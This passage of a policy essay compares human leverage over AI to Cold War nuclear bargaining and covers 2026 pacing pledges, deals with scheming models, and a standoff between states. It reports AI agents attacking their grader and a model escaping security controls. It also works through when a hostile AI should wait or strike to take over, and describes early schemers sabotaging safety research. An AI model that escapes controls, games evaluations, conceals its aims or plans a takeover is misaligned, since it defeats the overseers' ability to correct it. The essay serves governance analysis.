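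OpenAI made a similar proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The statement does not say where the thresholds should be or who would enforce them.

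These plans partly depend on AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all intend to use AI more and more in their safety work. Checking everything the AI produces slows the work, but skipping checks may give a misaligned system the power to take over.

The proposals would slow the development of models, but they set no limit on robots or automatic factories. If Cotra is right that robots mainly lack intelligence, slower progress on models would also prolong AI's dependence on human labour. If Lee is right, the dependence will last for decades anyway, and the more urgent danger is a takeover by AI that still needs workers.

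### Pauses and promises in 2026

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do enormous damage. He wanted evaluators inside companies, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, but he committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

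Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one got round the company's security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks.

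At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. It also promised to wait 14 days, on a trial basis, before using a new leading model in research to make later models more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. Smaller-scale research continues.

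*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is at most about an eighth of the extra year or two he had hoped for. If nobody could work around it, a 14-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle between model generations by about 8%. The 60 to 90 days he wants in law would lengthen it by a third to a half.

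| Step | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | from September 2026 | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| OpenAI's training pause | September 2026 | nobody, since OpenAI could end it |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | nobody legally |
| US–China channel and talks | September 2026 | neither country's AI development |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | nobody, since Anthropic could end it |
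| British plan for a G20 agreement | November 2027 | nobody yet |

Californian and European Union law already require the largest developers to assess or disclose some risks, but neither sets a pace for AI development.

Britain hopes to get further when it leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He cited a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute said it was highly uncertain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking this agreement before introducing its own AI law. American support looks doubtful. Trump has dismissed guardrails,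 and in September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

Companies may also find it hard to slow down together without government help, because competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, does not think the industry needs to slow down, though he has an obvious interest in selling more chips. Other critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate.

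### Should people presume a hostile AI?

A sceptic can reply that nobody has shown such an adversary to be likely. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, is mainly about jobs, but it gives reasons to doubt the rapid change that the argument assumes. Narayanan expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution but to take decades to change how people work, just as factories needed 40 years to reorganise around electric power. In his team's tests of models from the previous two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He expects people to stay in control of AI as a crane operator controls a crane. If he is right, AI's dependence on people is an ordinary division of labour, and there may be no brief advantage to use.

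Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with past trends, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that this would automatically lead to superintelligence. His evidence about slow adoption applies less well to AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. Poor reliability limits AI's use in attacks less than its use in products, because an attacker that fails often may need to succeed only once.

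The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do serious things nobody asked for. But the agents tried to break into the system that was grading them, which looks more like cheating on a test than hostility to people. Independent evaluators and incident reports are worth having whether or not agents are hostile, since they can also uncover carelessness and misuse. Deliberately keeping AI dependent on human labour is harder to justify without presuming hostility. It would sacrifice some of the benefits of automation and, if Yamakawa is right, might help cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

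## How human leverage over AI differs from a state's lead over a rival

If some AI systems turned out to be hostile while they still needed people to run power plants and make chips, people would have a temporary advantage, as Washington had over Moscow in 1946. That advantage should be easier to use in some ways, because people build AI systems and pay for whatever would make them independent. But people are less united than a single government, and they may not know that they have an opponent.

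### People build and train the other side

American officials could not choose Stalin's aims or look inside his laboratories. AI developers choose what a system learns from, and they can test it as often as they like and retrain it if they dislike the results. No government has had such access to a rival. This access makes a temporary advantage over AI much easier to use, provided developers understand what they are inspecting.

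Humans so far understand little about AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI. He expects each side to misjudge the other's strength, because test scores do not show how likely either side is to win a conflict and there has been no earlier conflict to learn from. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also see nothing to bargain about.

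### People control the investment

In Fearon's model, a rising state can avoid war only by limiting the sources of its new strength. Washington could not do this for the Soviet Union, whose government decided for itself whether to build a bomb. Humans stand to lose power to AI, but they control the sources of its strength because they decide whether to build robot factories and train stronger models. Factories are also hard to hide, which should help if Debs and Monteiro are right about visible investment. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow and how far AI may improve other AI.

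This advantage depends on the investment staying large and physical. Scher and colleagues propose an international ban on training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, with monitoring above 10²². They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would fall below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient methods, though they dislike the idea. Limits on robots and chip factories should hold for longer, because factories are harder to copy than programs.

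### Each company gains by automating first

Truman could have refused to build the hydrogen bomb, but no single person can make such a decision about automation, because competing companies and governments control it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that companies that refuse to let AI make decisions will lose to those that allow it, and that armies face the same pressure.

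Each company can gain by automating even when all of them would be better off if none did. Suppose that automating earns a company 3 but weakens human control of AI, causing 5 in harm that all the companies share equally. With five companies, each bears only 1 of the harm it causes, so it gains 2 by automating. If all five automate, each earns 3 and loses 5. Two companies would do no better, since each would bear only 2.5 of the harm it caused and would still gain by automating. A single owner would hold back, since it would bear all the harm. Companies bound by an enforceable rule would also hold back. In practice, much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, so companies have even less reason for restraint than in this example.

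This makes the window much harder to use than the atomic monopoly was, unless governments can bind the companies and one another.

### The cost of switching AI off

The United States did not depend on the Soviet economy in 1946, but people may come to depend on AI more as AI depends on them less. Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems that start by handling emails and end up managing supply chains too complex for anyone to follow, while people lose the skills to take over again. They compare switching off such systems to switching off the power grid. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that a superintelligent AI might keep copies of itself in several places, so people could disrupt society by trying to shut it down and still not stop it.

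A threat to switch AI off is believable only if hospitals, banks and armies can work without it for a while. Keeping that ability takes resources that competitors will be tempted to use elsewhere. Mutual dependence also has a benefit, because trading partners have more to lose from a conflict. For this reason, Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights. Those rights might make peace more likely, but they would not strengthen the human side in a dispute.

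Withholding labour is also hard to coordinate. Technicians who walked out of a power plant would lose their wages, and perhaps their jobs, for a benefit shared by everyone, and others might replace them. Goldstein argues for making coordination harder among AI systems, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. The human workers would face the same problem as the mob. A government could order the power shut off without waiting for volunteers, but only in its own territory. Human leverage of this kind is therefore much weaker than it appears unless several governments are willing to act together.

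### An AI that hides its aims and waits

The US government knew that the Soviet Union was a rival. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile AI might give no sign that it was one. It might never age, so waiting decades would matter little to it. It could use that time to gain trust and resources and become indispensable to energy, finance and health care, until people could no longer resist it. Leaders who plan only a few years ahead would be at a disadvantage.

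The argument assumes that the AI's goals will last that long. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training will probably change an AI unless it can prevent this. Companies also replace their models often, and a successor may have different goals. An AI that waits may therefore lose its chance.

A calculation like the one for Ultra shows when waiting would still make sense. Suppose an AI can try to take over only once, with a 1% chance of success now or a 60% chance in five years. If its goals have a 50% chance of surviving each year, waiting gives it about a 1.9% chance of success overall, so it should wait. If they have only a 40% chance of surviving each year, waiting gives it about 0.6%, so it should act now. The two options are equal when the yearly chance is about 44%. Waiting can be the better choice even for an AI whose goals probably won't survive the five years,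 because an early attempt would almost certainly fail. But its chances are poor either way, which gives it a reason to consider an offer.

Concealment also makes it harder to notice when human leverage is running out. This matters more if AI abilities grow suddenly rather than smoothly. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can prevent war when power shifts gradually, but may fail when it shifts suddenly. Some abilities of language models have appeared suddenly as developers trained larger versions. If the abilities that matter for independence also appear suddenly, people could lose most of their leverage between one assessment and the next.

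### Making deals with an AI

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering payment to AI systems that may be schemers, meaning that they appear to cooperate with their developers while secretly pursuing other aims. It concerns early schemers, which have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future but could help people stop a more dangerous successor. In its imagined example, an AI in March 2028 sees no realistic way to take over, but it quietly sabotages safety research, mainly to keep people from developing tools that could expose or change its aims. A stronger model, released that December, eventually takes over. A deal with the first AI might have exposed the danger in time.

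Under such a deal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop its sabotage, reveal any security flaws it knew of and show that its aims differed from its developers' aims. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

An early scheming AI has poor alternatives, since a stronger model will soon replace it. That model probably won't share the early AI's goals and has made no agreement to reward it. The early AI is therefore like the declining state in Fearon's model, or Ukraine with its ageing warheads, because what it has to offer will soon be worth less.

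Redwood Research uses Fearon's account of war to explain why the two sides might still fail to agree. One obstacle is private information. An AI that admits to scheming reveals its main secret before it knows how people will use that information. The two sides might also want something they cannot divide, though Redwood Research thinks this is rare. The main obstacle is the commitment problem.

The AI has several reasons to doubt a human promise. It is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a company that fails to pay. Developers often tell AI systems untrue things, and sometimes train them to believe false facts, so the offer may look like another test. The AI also normally forgets a negotiation once it is over, while the company can keep a record of everything the AI said.

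People have equally good reasons to doubt the AI. They cannot confirm that it has given up trying to take over, and a promise made in one conversation may not affect its behaviour in the next. An AI that was never scheming might also claim it was, and accept a deal it cannot carry out.

The company can offset some of this distrust by offering more. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it, so that refusing the deal is worth 1. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will keep their promise, they must promise it something it values at more than 5. An AI with a 30% chance of taking over would want a promise worth more than 150, which exceeds the value of complete control. Very large promises are also harder to believe. An AI that wants something modest, such as its own well-being or better treatment of animals, should accept a much smaller offer.

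The foundation is meant to make the promise more believable, since the AI would have to rely more on the trustees than on the company. Redwood Research also suggests paying immediately for improvements that people can verify, and a rule that companies never lie to an AI in messages carrying a marker that only they can produce. These steps would protect the AI better than Ukraine was protected in Budapest, because the money would leave the company's hands. But the trustees would still be people, the law might not hold them to their task, and the company would still control the AI itself. The company's best reason to keep its word may be that later models will learn from their training data whether it paid earlier ones, but that reason would weaken once the company no longer needed their help.

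Goldstein considers AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, with which bargaining would be harder. The most important disputes would be over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker at once, and people who let an AI improve itself become relatively weaker with each improvement, so any compromise changes the terms of the next one. The two sides would also lack familiar limits on violence. States sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating a territory for AI systems, for example in Antarctica, to give both sides a border to respect. This might also give the AI systems the independent base they had lacked.

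### When states also compete for a lead

Governments that want to preserve human leverage over AI may also want to use AI against each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power. They think AI will take over AI research, a small lead will then grow too large to close, and the leader will develop weapons that can disarm its rivals cheaply.

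A lead can grow in terms of progress while staying the same length in time. Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival when AI takes over its research and makes it ten times faster, a figure Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. But the rival then speeds up too, and remains six months behind. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival or gain some other lasting advantage, such as far more computing power.

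Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of advanced AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. Baruch also negotiated from a position of strength, but many American officials expected the atomic lead to shrink. If the American lead in AI kept growing, China would have to trust a country that was becoming much stronger, and it would have a motive to attack before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission has recommended. They argue that satellites would easily find the site, and they do not expect China to wait for the project to succeed.

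Amadori and colleagues note that the dominance doctrine also assumes the winner can control its AI. If it can't, a lead over China is of little use. The race would encourage governments to hand research over to AI sooner, and so to give up human leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects a standoff rather than a monopoly, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival approaching dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its power or cooling systems through computer networks, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments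 make clear how they would respond to each threat, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake.

Such a standoff could help people keep their leverage over AI. It would delay the most powerful systems, and the owners of a data centre that a rival can disable could probably disable it themselves if an AI got out of control. But it requires governments to be willing to attack. In 1964 the United States was far stronger than China and still preferred a Chinese bomb to an unprovoked strike. Governments may be more willing to use secret sabotage, which is less risky and easier to deny. They would also have to choose the right target, and American analysts were wrong about the plant at Baotou. The decisive step in an AI project might be a better algorithm, which would not show up in satellite photographs.

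A leading country could also use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Some people hope AI could do much of the safety research in that time. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust.

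The margin may also be smaller than the leader thinks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is a warning against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects rivals to stay close behind even with wartime secrecy. And a government would have to be willing to give up its lead. The United States went ahead with its hydrogen bomb test in 1952, though it could probably have postponed the test safely.

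### The case against the analogy

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI even when both sides are governments. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and found that they often acknowledge differences like those on Zaidi and Dafoe's list. The works also note that nuclear weapons arrived only once, and that nobody can test what another policy would have done in the 1940s.

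Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed and why, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. AI does not have to resemble a bomb closely for these uses, since people can learn from a policy that worked for uranium even if it would fail for software.

Her defence is less convincing when the rival state is compared to AI itself. A theory of deterrence or bargaining needs two parties with fairly stable aims, and AI systems may not have them. Different copies of one model might have different aims, or none that last beyond a single task. The theory also fails if AI becomes vastly more powerful than people. Goldstein limits his own model to AI of roughly human power, because people do not bargain with the ants they step on. The analogy may therefore apply only while AI is about as powerful as people, and that period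 could be short.

Comparing AI to a rival state could also do harm. Goldstein warns that conflict becomes more likely if people treat AI systems as a despised out-group or blame them for lost jobs, and talk of leverage and rivals could encourage both. People who expect an enemy may also overlook the more ordinary loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which companies and armies hand AI one decision after another for sensible reasons, without any AI planning to take over.

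No leading state in the Cold War lost its advantage as completely as people would if they lost control of AI altogether. The United States could still negotiate, rearm and correct its mistakes after it lost its atomic monopoly, but people might have no such second chance with AI.
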